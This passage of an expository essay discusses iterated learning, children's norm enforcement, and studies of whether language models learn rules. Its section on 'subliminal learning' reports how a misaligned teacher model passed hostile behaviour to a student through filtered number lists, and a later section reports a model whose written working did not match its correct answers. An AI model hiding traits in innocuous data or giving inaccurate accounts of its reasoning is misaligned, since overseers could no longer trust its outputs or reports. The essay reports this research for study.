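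The participants were 288 psychology students. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar and adjusted a vertical bar to the height they thought went with it. In the first 50 trials, which were for training, the computer showed the correct height after each answer. In the next 50 it gave no feedback, and half the horizontal bars were new. The student's answers in these later trials became the "correct" heights for the next student, though none of the students knew this.

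The first student in each chain learned one of four functions: a rising straight line, a falling straight line, a U-shaped curve or a random pairing of the bars. Each function had eight chains of nine students, making 32 chains in all. In 28 chains, the students ended up with a rising straight line, including 20 of the 24 chains that had started with a different function. Three chains ended with a falling line, including one that had started with random pairs, and one did not settle.

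This is good evidence for the prediction, because the chains revealed a bias that researchers had already measured in single learners. It is weaker evidence for the exact theorem, which predicts how often each function should appear in the long run. Eight chains of nine people for each starting point are too few to check that. The experiment also gave each learner only one pass through 50 examples, which favours drift.

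*Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* applies the same method to colour names. Students in a laboratory chain don't compete or bargain over words, so if the chain ends with a system of colour terms like those in human societies, biases in learning may explain much of the resemblance. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* likens the changes in human chains to the drift that occurs when AI systems repeatedly turn pictures into words and words into pictures.

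### Several teachers

A chain has one learner in each generation, but Griffiths and Kalish also proved a version of the result for a very large population in which each newcomer learns from one randomly chosen member. The *proportion* of people who use each rule then approaches the prior. In the example with A and B, 80 per cent of the community would end up using A and 20 per cent B, so two people picked at random would use the same rule only 68 per cent of the time. This is well short of the agreement that needs explaining, since neighbours don't have to find out which of two rules the other uses for "red".

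In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, Smith (2009) let newcomers hear each item from a different person and got much more agreement. The newcomers still sampled from their posteriors. In one example, the prior for the first of two grammars was 0.6, speakers made errors 5 per cent of the time, and half the population began with each grammar. If each newcomer heard three items from a single teacher, 60 per cent of the population ended up with the first grammar. If the items could come from different teachers, 98 per cent did. The chance that two random speakers shared a grammar was 52 per cent in the first population and 97 per cent in the second.

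Learners overreact to a majority. Suppose a newcomer hears two items typical of the second grammar and one typical of the first. Together, these items are 19 times as likely under the second grammar, so the newcomer adopts it 93 per cent of the time, even though only two of the three items support it and the newcomer's prior favours the first. Whichever grammar is more common therefore tends to become more common still in the next generation.

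In this model, the outcome again depends on where the population starts. If fewer than about 45 per cent of the population had begun with the first grammar, the second would have taken over, even though every newcomer was biased against it. In a larger model with 27 grammars, Smith found that some grammars with a fairly high prior ended up rarer than those with the lowest prior. So a bias that all learners share need not show in what they end up doing, and a community can keep an arbitrary rule because most of its members already have it, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a convention.

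Smith's learners mistakenly treat everything they hear as the product of one grammar. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, found that even with only two samplers in each generation, a chain can move away from the prior, and they attribute this to the same mistake. If half a community uses A and half uses B, a newcomer who listens to everyone will hear "a" half the time, but neither rule the newcomer considers produces "a" half the time. Smith accepts that learners who realize that speakers may differ might restore the original result. Whether real children allow for such differences is an empirical question. A child who assumes that everybody speaks one language is usually right, and learning on that assumption helps to keep the community's language uniform.

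Ferdinand and Zuidema also gave the members of a population different priors. The members' choices still became more alike as they learned from more shared data. This partly answers Turner's doubt that people with different histories could come to share anything, because common examples can make people's choices more alike even when their biases stay different. However, the learners all chose from the same three hypotheses.

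### A world with gaps in it

What people talk about also affects which rules last. In *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, Perfors and Navarro (2011) noticed that Griffiths and Kalish's proof assumes that a language implies nothing about what its speakers will encounter. If learners instead expect a language to suit the things around them, seeing those things makes some languages more plausible than others. They show that the chain then approximately approaches a mixture of the posteriors that learners would have after seeing typical things from the world, before hearing any words for them. This requires each learner to see a representative sample of those things.

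They tested this with 36 squares of six sizes and six shades from black to white. In one version, both size and shade changed in even steps. In another, there was a gap between the three smaller sizes and the three larger ones, and in a third, a gap between the three darker shades and the three lighter ones. At the start of each chain, every square had a different made-up word, assigned at random. Each person studied the words for half the squares and then named all 36, and these names went to the next person.

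After 20 people, the number of words had fallen sharply. The words mostly divided the squares by size when the sizes had a gap, and by shade when the shades had a gap. Perfors and Navarro scored how well the final words matched each division, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. In both cases, the match with the expected division averaged 0.70, and the match with the other division was below 0.1. With even steps, the words matched neither division better than chance.

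Each version had only two chains, though the two agreed. The experiment doesn't show that bias was unimportant, because people didn't have to draw boundaries at the gaps, and a tendency to do so is itself a bias. But people with the same bias ended up with different words because they had different squares to name. Turner's riders, who learned to sit alike because horses throw those who don't, are a similar case.

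### Putting an old rule to new use

These models take the learners' list of rules as given. In *The Evolution of Simple Rule-Following* (2013), the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett asked how a rule might arise among agents that have none, and how it might later come to serve a different purpose. His example is a jay that gets rewards for choosing correctly between neighbouring colours in an ordered series, and then chooses correctly between colours it has never seen together.

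Barrett models this with signalling games, which David Lewis introduced and Brian Skyrms adapted to agents that learn by trial and error. One part of the system sends signals about what it detects, and another part acts on them. At first both behave at random. Whenever an act succeeds, that act and the signals that led to it become a little more likely. Over many rounds, the parts can come to follow the order, although neither had it built in at the start.

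The agent can then apply the old disposition to new stimuli, if it learns to treat each of them as it treats one of the old ones. Suppose a bird can already rank five colours and now meets five shapes, also in a fixed order. There are ten pairs of shapes, and its training covers only the four neighbouring pairs. If the bird learned each pair separately, there would be 2^6, or 64, possible ways for it to respond to the other six. If it instead matches each shape to a colour, only one matching gets all four trained pairs right, and that matching also gets the other six right.

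So a rule that evolved for one purpose can become an inductive bias for another. This partly explains where biases come from, but as with learning new words, reuse helps only if the new case resembles the old one. If the shapes formed a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, no matching with the colours would work.

Barrett calls the result rule-following, but in the terms used here it is closer to Sellars's pattern-governed behaviour. Rewards shape what the agents do, and the agents can treat a choice as mistaken only by becoming less likely to repeat it. Still, a creature that extends an order to new things has something more general than a list of trained responses.

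### Traits that pass through numbers

In all these cases a learner picks up a pattern from examples of it. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a "teacher" model, a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format, and trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and about 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

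Another teacher had begun giving malicious answers after training on insecure computer code. The researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10 per cent of a set of open-ended questions. The original model gave no such answers, and students trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers gave them to under 1 per cent of the questions.

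The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt, without training it on them, did not pass on the trait either. So the numbers do not seem to contain a message about owls that any clever reader could decode.

A simple calculation helps explain this. Suppose the student starts with connection strengths θ and the teacher has strengths θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. Their outputs on any task then differ by roughly JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each connection. One small training step to reduce that difference changes the student's connections in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not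 away from it, even if the trait concerns animals. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a single small step. If the student starts from different strengths, it no longer differs from the teacher by just Δ, and imitating the numbers need not give it the trait.

They also showed the effect in a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The student trained only on images of random noise, learning to copy some extra outputs of the teacher that had no assigned meaning. This training included no digits or labels. The student could then identify more than half of the digits in a standard test, provided it had started with the same connection strengths as the teacher.

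Like Turner's newcomers, the student in these experiments could learn only from performances, and these were very uninformative. They still brought its internal workings closer to the teacher's, because the two were already identical except for a small change. No two children begin with identical brains, so this is a poor model of upbringing. But it shows that a shared starting point can do a lot to make up for poor lessons, and that learners who have one can pick up more than anyone meant to teach them.

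### The common list

Griffiths and Kalish assume that all learners in a chain have the same hypotheses, the same prior and the same way of choosing. They also assume that learners know how likely a speaker with each rule is to say each thing. A rule that isn't among the hypotheses can't appear, however often someone demonstrates it. If the villagers' only hypotheses were sorting by handles, glaze, height or width, a newcomer who saw a thousand pots sorted by the curve of the neck would still learn one of those four rules, or find that none of them fitted.

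This assumption is less demanding than it may sound. The prior sums up everything that makes a rule easier or harder to learn, including limits on memory and what the learner knows about other subjects. None of it has to be innate, and Griffiths and Kalish do not claim that children keep a list of grammars in their heads. People could satisfy the assumption by responding to lessons in the same way, even if their mental processes were quite different. But the theorem assumes this similarity of response, which is a large part of what an account of reproduction has to explain.

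The list also includes languages that nobody could tell apart from what their speakers say. In the simulation with coloured shapes, each of the four compositional languages has a twin among the 256 holistic ones that uses the same four words. A speaker of the compositional language builds each word from a syllable for the colour and a syllable for the shape, while a speaker of the twin treats them as four separate words. If the two groups of languages have equal priors, a learner who hears these words is 64 times as likely to adopt the compositional language as its twin, and a thousand more examples would not change that figure. If the compositional languages have a combined prior of only 0.01, the learner is more likely to adopt the twin. Griffiths and Kalish can say which language a simulated speaker has because they wrote both into the list. A listener could find out only by going beyond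 the four meanings, for example by teaching the speaker the word for a green circle and then asking for the word for a green square.

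## How children and language models tell a norm from a habit (2008 onwards)

Learners in models of iterated learning pick up what earlier learners did but never object when somebody does it differently, whereas children do. Psychologists have used children's objections to study whether they take an action to be a norm or a habit.

Suppose a girl watches her grandfather deal cards. He taps the deck twice and gives each player five cards. The taps are just his habit, but dealing five cards is a rule of the game, and the other players would complain if he dealt six. As long as he deals as usual, she sees the taps as often as the five cards, and she can't tell from his movements which one matters. If she copies everything he does, she will deal correctly without knowing which part the other players require.

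### Protesting at a puppet

*The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) reports two studies with children aged two and three. An adult showed each child a simple game with an invented name, such as "daxing". The adult performed one action and called it daxing, then performed another and treated it as a mistake. After the child had a turn, a puppet worked by a second experimenter asked to join in, said it was going to dax, and performed the wrong action. In the control conditions, the puppet made the same movement in a context where it was not a mistake.

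Almost all the children protested the mistakes to some degree, and many objected explicitly, saying things like "You can't do that! It is wrong!" According to *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, the three-year-olds, and to some extent even the two-year-olds, used normative language. The control conditions matter because a child who just disliked the movement would object to it in any context.

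A follow-up made the same point with familiar objects. Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, gave the objects their ordinary use in one place and a special use, as part of a game, in another. Someone then used them in the ordinary way, which was correct in the first place and a mistake in the second. Tomasello (2016), in *Cultural Learning Redux*, writes that when children in such experiments have learned to play one way on one table and another way on a different table, they step in if a puppet plays the wrong way for its table.

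The children corrected the puppet's daxing even though its mistakes did them no harm, whereas a boy who shouts when his sister takes his toy may only want it back. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) therefore describe the children's understanding as "agent-neutral", meaning that they apply the rule to anyone who plays. However, Tomasello reports that three-year-olds admonish members of their own group more often than outsiders, perhaps because they think their own people should know better.

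### One action, seen once

The adult who taught daxing helped the children a good deal by naming the right action and marking the wrong one as a mistake. Later experiments with three-year-olds (Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello, 2016) and 18-month-olds (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2019) removed this help. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2022), the children saw one person perform an action on an object once, with no sign that anybody approved of it.

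Children who were then given the object usually repeated the action. Others watched a puppet move the object, either as the adult had or differently. When the puppet did it differently, the children often put the object back where the adult had placed it, or said "No!", "Stop!" or "Must go in there!" The 2016 paper called this "promiscuous" normativity, because the children seemed to infer a norm without being given evidence of one.

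A child like this would hold the other players to her grandfather's taps as well as to the five cards. This inductive bias helps a newcomer because adults who handle an unfamiliar object deliberately are often using it as others in their community do. A child who assumes this can learn a rule without seeing several examples or being scolded. But she learns the community's rules quickly partly because she does not separate them from habits.

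Older children and adults also confuse norms with habits. Heyes cites an experiment in which children aged four to 13 learned that listening to a certain kind of music was common in a group. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained this with phrases such as "that's not allowed". In a survey of adults in 30 European countries, people who thought a questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid tax, was more common also tended to find it easier to justify. The survey shows only a correlation, and people may overestimate how common their own vices are. The music experiment is better evidence, because the children knew nothing about the group except what its members usually did.

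### Copying steps that do nothing

Children also copy parts of an action that serve no purpose. Psychologists call this over-imitation. If an adult strokes a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, a child who wants what is inside may stroke the jar too. Tomasello says that great apes don't do this, and that children copy an action even more precisely when they cannot see a clear goal in it.

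Over-imitation can help a practice survive, even though it looks foolish. Suppose potters mix crushed pottery into their clay, which makes new pots less likely to crack in the fire, and nobody remembers the reason. An apprentice who copies only the steps she understands may leave this one out. If each apprentice has a one in five chance of dropping it, and nobody rediscovers it, the chance that it lasts ten generations is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. If each has only a one in 50 chance of dropping it, the figure is about 82 per cent. Tomasello uses the term "ratchet effect" for the way human techniques improve over many generations. Improvements can accumulate only if learners keep the ones they already have. However, over-imitation preserves useless steps just as well, such as tapping each pot before firing it.

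A child could copy the use of the feather because she thinks it helps to open the jar, because she wants to be like the adult, or because she thinks that this is how one opens such jars. Tomasello stresses the wish to be like other members of the group. He mentions that infants copy speakers of their own language more than speakers of another. Paulus and Schmidt, in *The early development of the normative mind*, count over-imitation among the signs that children's early learning depends on norms.

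Copying alone cannot show which of these reasons a child has, but her reaction to someone who leaves out the feather might. If she only wanted to be like the adult, she would have little reason to mind. Yet three-year-olds object when a puppet fails to do what an adult did, saying things like "No, it does not go like this!" This suggests that they think the adult's way is the right way, though a child who believed that the jar would not open without the feather might say the same.

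Children copy selectively. In a 2002 experiment that Tomasello describes, 14-month-olds saw an adult switch on a light with her head. They copied her if her hands had been free but used their own hands if hers had been full, apparently because they saw that she'd had no choice. Some psychologists explain this result by simpler processes, but Tomasello says later studies with other tasks have confirmed it.

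### Brinck on games and norms

The philosopher Ingar Brinck thinks the puppet experiments show less than Rakoczy and his colleagues claim. They based daxing on John Searle's idea of a constitutive rule, which has the form "X counts as Y in context C". For instance, kicking the ball into the net counts as scoring in football. In *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* (2014), Brinck objects that such rules only define an activity. The rules of football define a goal but don't oblige anyone to score one, whereas a social norm sets out what people ought to do, and they can deserve blame for breaking it. *Young Children Enforce Social Norms* (2012), by contrast, calls the rules of games "constitutive norms" and gives moving a pawn backwards in chess as an example of violating one.

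In *Understanding social norms and constitutive rules*, Brinck (2015) compares two footballers who each announce that they are going to score. The first sits down behind the ball and touches it with his back. He hasn't scored, so another player tells him he is mistaken and offers to show him how. The second shoves the goalkeeper to the ground while kicking the ball into the net. He has done something forbidden, and people reproach him.

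Brinck thinks the puppet resembles the man sitting behind the ball, because it says it will dax and then does something else. She says the children in the videos first tried to help, and got angry only when the puppet kept ignoring their advice. She thinks they were informing the puppet about the game, not enforcing a norm. Schmidt and colleagues had already replied to this sort of interpretation in 2012 by pointing to children who told on the puppet ("Look, he is doing it wrongly!"). Brinck answers that pointing out an error is often the first step in helping.

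She also objects that the experimenters counted any general statement about how the game goes, and any use of "wrong" or "correct", as a normative protest. "It goes here" may only describe the game, and "wrong" can mean "mistaken" as easily as "forbidden". In a 2014 study by Köymen and colleagues, pairs of children sorted objects together, and in some pairs one child had learned to sort by colour and the other by shape. Three-year-olds almost always protested with phrases like "This goes here". Five-year-olds, and especially seven-year-olds, were more likely to say "You must do it like this", and seven-year-olds who disagreed would negotiate a new rule. Brinck concludes that three-year-olds understand what defines a game but not yet what it is to be under an obligation.

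Her distinction is sound, and it should make us cautious about using these games to explain how children learn to be fair or keep promises. It matters less for words and numbers. Wittgenstein's pupil, who writes 1004 after 1000, is like the man sitting behind the ball. His teacher tells him that this is not adding 2, without accusing him of anything. A child who says "that's not daxing" similarly measures the puppet's action against a standard, which the puppet invoked by saying what it was about to do. That ability is the important one for explaining how newcomers come to share the use of a word, whether or not the child also blames the puppet.

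The single-action experiments are also harder for Brinck to explain, because the adult did not teach the children a game. A child who says "Must go in there!" has no definition of daxing to pass on. Brinck could say that the child made up a definition from what the adult did, but then it is surprising that the child expects the puppet to know it.

### Heyes on where norm psychology comes from

Cecilia Heyes accepts that the protests tend to make the puppet conform, but she doubts that young children need any idea of a rule to protest. Her opponents are nativists, who think that human beings genetically inherit mental mechanisms specifically for dealing with norms. In a model that Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006, children use one innate mechanism to detect their community's norms and learn what they require. Another stores the norms and makes children want to comply with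 them and punish people who don't.

Heyes explains the protests in the single-action experiments without this machinery:

1. The child has just seen the adult's action, so it is familiar, and adults have often rewarded her for copying them.
2. The puppet then does something else. Unexpected events tend to be unpleasant, and the child also misses the good feeling she was expecting.
3. She acts to bring back the familiar action. She has learned from experience that "No!", "Stop!" and "must" are words that make other people change what they are doing.

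The same processes help rats and birds learn about food. Heyes argues that it would be odd for children to be thinking about norms here, because one person's single action is no evidence of what a group does or approves of. This argument is weaker than her alternative explanation, because a child who wrongly believes that everyone must tap the deck twice must still have some idea of what a norm is.

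Heyes's account can accommodate the controls in both the daxing experiments and the experiments with two locations. In the daxing experiments, the children had already seen the adult make the wrong movement, but the adult had treated it as an accident and the children had practised only the right one, so they could still expect the right one. In the experiments with two locations, what a child expects can depend on where she is. This explanation gives the child expectations that are specific to a game and a place and that extend to any player. Such an expectation, together with a readiness to correct people who depart from it, already does much of what a rule does, although on Heyes's account the child still lacks any idea that *other people* expect something of her.

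Heyes thinks children get this idea later, from other people. She thinks conversation teaches them to think explicitly about what is allowed or required, much as lessons teach them to read. She calls such a culturally learned way of thinking a "cognitive gadget". Her evidence includes a finding that children use more modal verbs, the class that includes "must" and "should", if their parents do. Her theory predicts this correlation, but it could also arise if parents pass on genes that make their children talkative.

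Tomasello rejects a similar claim, which he attributes to a 2014 paper by Heyes and Chris Frith, that the skills of imitation come from culture. He argues that culture could not exist without these skills, and he cites a study in which one-year-olds in three very different cultures acquired the basic ones at similar ages. But the infants in all three places had faces to watch and adults who responded to them, so similar experience could also explain the similar ages.

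### Evidence that would decide

The universality, importance and early appearance of norms are often cited for the nativist view, but they are not enough to show whether it is correct. Every known society has norms, but societies facing similar problems could have developed them independently. Reading is also important, and nobody thinks that evolution gave us a special mechanism for it. Children protest at an early age, but we can't tell what this implies until we know what they had the chance to learn by then.

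Heyes suggests an experiment on the protests that would make the puppet's right and wrong actions equally familiar to children and vary how much the children had been rewarded for copying. If children protested just as much at the wrong action when it was equally familiar, and earlier rewards made no difference, the results would count against her explanation. If the protests faded as the wrong action became familiar, or grew with more rewards for copying, the nativists would lose one of their best pieces of evidence.

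To settle the larger disagreement, researchers would need records of what children hear and see before they begin to correct others. If children who had met very little correction or talk of rules still developed normative thinking at the usual age, that would support the nativists. If the ability instead varied with these experiences across families and societies, and improved with training, that would support Heyes. Studies of adopted children would help, because a child's resemblance to her adoptive parents cannot come from shared genes.

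On the nativist view, a generation that grew up without hearing anyone discuss right and wrong would lack its parents' norms but could quickly develop others. If Heyes is right, it would also lack part of the ability to think of anything as a norm.

### Language models in a community with a secret rule

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether language models can work out a norm from people's reactions, using other models in place of people. Three models discussed difficult multiple-choice questions. Two acted as established members of a community and enforced its norm, which might be to include a light-bulb emoji in every message. The third, a small model called Gemma-3 4B, was a newcomer that had not been told the norm. When its message followed the norm, the members shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. When its message broke the norm,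 they replied only "No response" and did not explain what it had done wrong.

Of the 48 norms, 38 came from a standard test of whether models follow instructions, and included rules such as using exactly three paragraphs. The other ten used made-up words, such as "drendal" in place of "and". Wynn and colleagues wanted arbitrary norms so that the newcomer would have to learn them on the spot rather than rely on its earlier training. That worked better for "drendal" than for beginning with "Great question!" or including "As an AI language model", which chatbots tend to write anyway.

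The newcomer went through 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion on each. At first it mostly watched, and later it mostly took part. In the simplest version, it had only a record of its last ten discussions. It rarely followed the norm, even when a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, took its place. The other versions passed the newcomer's draft to a "normative module", a separate call to a language model that rewrote the message to fit the community. Wynn and colleagues compared four kinds:

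- **Direct Edit** rewrote the draft to match transcripts of the members' conversations.
- **Infer + Edit** first described the norm in a sentence or two, then applied the description.
- **Contrastive** compared the members' messages with messages of the newcomer's that had met with refusal.
- **Theory of Mind** kept a record of what each member seemed to believe the norm was, and revised its own guess.

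Direct Edit did best, following the norm about 61 per cent of the time on average. Much depended on the model inside the module. Infer + Edit managed 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B. The kind of norm mattered as well:

| What the norm required | Average rate of following it |
|---|---|
| Inserting a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
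| Using a word at least a certain number of times | 42% |
| Replacing a word with a made-up one | 30% |
| Using something an exact number of times | 17% |

These figures are rough, since the paper's full list of results gives different averages for some norms. They also don't separate failing to learn a norm from failing to carry it out. A model that writes "true" three times when the norm is exactly twice may have learned the norm but miscounted. Other results are hard to explain as either kind of failure. Qwen3 8B with Direct Edit began messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time when that was the norm.

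### Habits as distractors

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that the community did not enforce, and counted how often the newcomer copied them. For example, one member might always include a star, while the norm was to include a lightning bolt. In general, the better a combination of module and model followed the norm, the more it also copied the habits, and many combinations copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which took refusals into account, copied somewhat less. But a Theory of Mind module that correctly identified the lightning bolt as a norm also inferred that every message needed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

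A further test limited the newcomer to 200 words, so copying the members' long-winded habits left less room for the rest of its reply. Opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, for example, would take up about half the limit. An agent that knew which behaviour got replies could have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm, but both correct answers and norm-following fell steeply with nearly every module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model until then, both fell by more than half.

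Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate without inferring what the community enforces. They contrast the models with children, who copy fewer pointless actions when they lose something by doing so, as Keupp and colleagues found with preschoolers in 2016.

The models' behaviour fits this conclusion, but some of the copying has a simpler explanation. The instructions for Direct Edit were to make the message consistent with the "communication patterns" in the transcripts, and a member's habit of adding stars is one of those patterns. Copying every mark was also a good strategy when extra marks carried no penalty. If any one of four marks might be the password, a message with all four is sure to get a reply, while a message with one chosen at random gets a reply a quarter of the time. The newcomer had a clear reason to choose between marks only in the test with a word limit.

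### Where the comparison with children breaks down

The contrast between selective children and indiscriminate models is overstated. No child took part in this experiment, and the children in the 2016 study had an advantage over the newcomer. They were copying actions with a physical goal, so they could see that some steps did nothing to achieve it. The newcomer had only the members' reactions to show that a lightning bolt gets a reply and a star does not, and children might do badly with that evidence too. The three-year-olds who corrected a puppet after seeing an adult do something once had even less reason than the newcomer to think they had found a norm.

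The distractors also make the task easier in one way than a child's. If each habit belongs to a single member, the newcomer can find the norm by copying only what all the members do, while ignoring refusals. That rule would fail if everyone shared a habit that nobody enforced, as when a whole family happens to tap the deck before dealing. One of the modules made roughly this mistake. When asked to describe a norm that required the phrase "As an AI language model", it included the phrase but added that members must give clear, structured reasoning. The members did reason that way, but nobody refused to answer those who didn't. Wynn and colleagues mention this case, but their measure of over-imitation counts only the habits they had planted, so it leaves this one out.

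The biggest difference is in what the researchers measured. Children in the puppet experiments corrected someone else with nothing obvious to gain, whereas the newcomer could only comply, and complying got it replies that improved its answers. Even a perfect score would show only that it had learned what gets a reply, as a parrot learns what gets a seed, and not that it had anything like Ginsborg's sense that a step is appropriate. Wynn and colleagues could come closer to the children's case by making a successful newcomer a member and introducing another newcomer who leaves out the lightning bolt but includes the star. Without being told to enforce anything, the new member could object to the missing lightning bolt, object to a missing star in someone else's message, or just carry on with the question.

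## Whether a trained model has the rule or only the outputs (2018 onwards)

In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, the newcomer's messages were the only evidence of what it had learned. Researchers can find out more about a trained model by testing it on cases unlike any in its training, and by altering its inner parts to see how this affects its answers.

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested networks that turned commands into actions. The training data included "walk twice", "look twice" and many other combinations, but "jump" appeared only by itself. When tested on "jump twice", the networks almost always got it wrong. This test case was out-of-distribution, meaning that it differed systematically from the cases in training. A child who can follow "walk twice" only has to learn "jump" to follow "jump twice", but nothing the networks had learned about "twice" carried over to a new verb.

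### Sums longer than any in the lessons

In 2026 Barman and colleagues ran a similar test on addition. They trained each of six small language models on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a certain length, then tested it on sums with longer numbers. An answer counted as right only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Right, up to that length | Right, 1–2 digits longer | Right, 3–4 digits longer |
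|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Memorization cannot explain the scores within the trained lengths. There are about 8 × 10^39 pairs of 20-digit numbers, so most of the sums in the test were almost certainly not in Qwen3-0.6B's training data. The model had learned something general enough to get three quarters of them right, yet it got none right when the numbers were a digit or two longer. So a model can learn more than individual answers and still not have the rule. It behaves a little like someone who means one of Kripke's quus-like functions, except that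 its wrong answers follow no obvious pattern.

People also make more mistakes on longer sums, but this doesn't mean they have forgotten how to add. Barman and colleagues reply that a learner with the rule should get worse gradually, whereas these models' accuracy drops suddenly. That is reasonable, but the test was also hard for reasons that have little to do with the rule. The models wrote their answers from left to right without any working, and the first digit of a sum can depend on the last column. For example, the answer to 499,999 + 500,000 begins with a 9, but the answer to 499,999 + 500,001 begins with a 1. The models also had not been trained on numbers that long. Barman and colleagues accept that their test does not fully separate the ability to read longer numbers from the ability to add them.

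The last row of the table suggests that the model failed partly because it couldn't tell which digits belonged together. For this version, Barman and colleagues labelled each digit with its column. The labels contain nothing about carrying, but they raised the score on the longest sums from zero to about a third. The training sums were of the same kind as before, so the improvement came from an inductive bias that the researchers had built in.

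A strong enough bias can determine the result for every longer case. Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025) show this for operations on lists in *Filter Equivariant Functions*. Suppose a learner sees only that [2, 3] becomes [3, 2]. The learner assumes that the operation ignores what the items are, and that deleting an item before the operation gives the same result as deleting it afterwards. These assumptions determine what [2, 4, 3] becomes. Deleting the 4 from the result must leave [3, 2], deleting the 2 must leave [3, 4], and deleting the 3 must leave [4, 2]. Only [3, 4, 2] fits all three. The same reasoning fixes the result for a list of any length, so a single example is enough to learn how to reverse a list. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic can still ask what justifies the two assumptions, but learners who share them will agree even about lists of 20,000 items after seeing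 that one example.

### A formula and its use

Barman and colleagues gave ten models a different test, which uses 214 pairs of school word problems to separate finding a rule from using it. In the first problem of one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the general formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. It then has to use its own formula to solve a second problem with the same structure, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53 of them and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is $3,485.

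Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same on the second problem, 91.6 and 90.2 per cent, when they could solve it however they liked. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. An ordinary exam would not have shown this difference. Barman and colleagues then increased the largest numbers in the problems to 13 digits. The Qwen models' scores fell to 43.5 and 30.4 per cent, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent, although it still wrote correct formulas more than 85 per cent of the time.

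They take this as evidence that forming a rule does not guarantee being able to apply it. But much of the fall is probably due to bad arithmetic. Someone who writes (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d* and then slips while multiplying two enormous numbers has not misunderstood the formula. One of the paper's controls also suggests this. When Qwen3-32B was told which number went with which variable but did not have to use a formula, it scored 45.3 per cent on the large numbers, hardly better than when it had to use one.

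### Right sums from wrong working

Asking for the working is more revealing. In another test, Barman and colleagues gave models a procedure for adding two numbers. At each step, the model adds the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, writes the last digit of the total to the left of the answer so far, keeps the new carry, and deletes the digits it has used. It must record the state of the calculation after every step and then give the sum.

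Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers, but only 24 of the 90 came with a correct record. For 55,900 + 40,560, it deleted the digits properly but wrote a 0 at every step, so its working led to 100,000. It then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all number lengths, it gave 594 correct sums, but only 28 matched the result of its working.

The model evidently got its sums by some procedure other than the one it had been told to use. In Quine's terms, the prescribed procedure fits the correct answers without guiding them. A test that looked only at the answers would have counted all 90 as successes. Tests with yes-or-no questions can miss even more such failures. OLMo-2-32B correctly answered 57.4 per cent of 500 geometry problems that spelled out the rule to apply, but it supported its answer with a sound derivation on only 17.6 per cent of the 500.

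Telling a model a rule can improve its answers without making them reliable. Barman and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, and told it to assume that they were until it reached one that wasn't. This improved its accuracy on short and medium-length sequences, but its accuracy still fell sharply on long ones. They also trained small models on every step of this procedure, using sequences of up to 40 numbers. These models could handle longer sequences than models trained only on the answers, but they too failed when the sequences got long enough.

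### The strongest models

None of the models in these tests was among the strongest of 2026. The largest, Llama-3.1-70B, dates from 2024, and Barman and colleagues turned off the mode in which Qwen3 models reason at length before answering. By 2026, frontier models had a very different record in mathematics. In September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems from the research organization Epoch AI. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

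The best models can very likely add two 21-digit numbers when allowed to write out the columns, so the small models' scores are weak evidence of what the best ones can do. Those scores do show that a model can do well on numbers of familiar lengths and fail completely on slightly longer ones.

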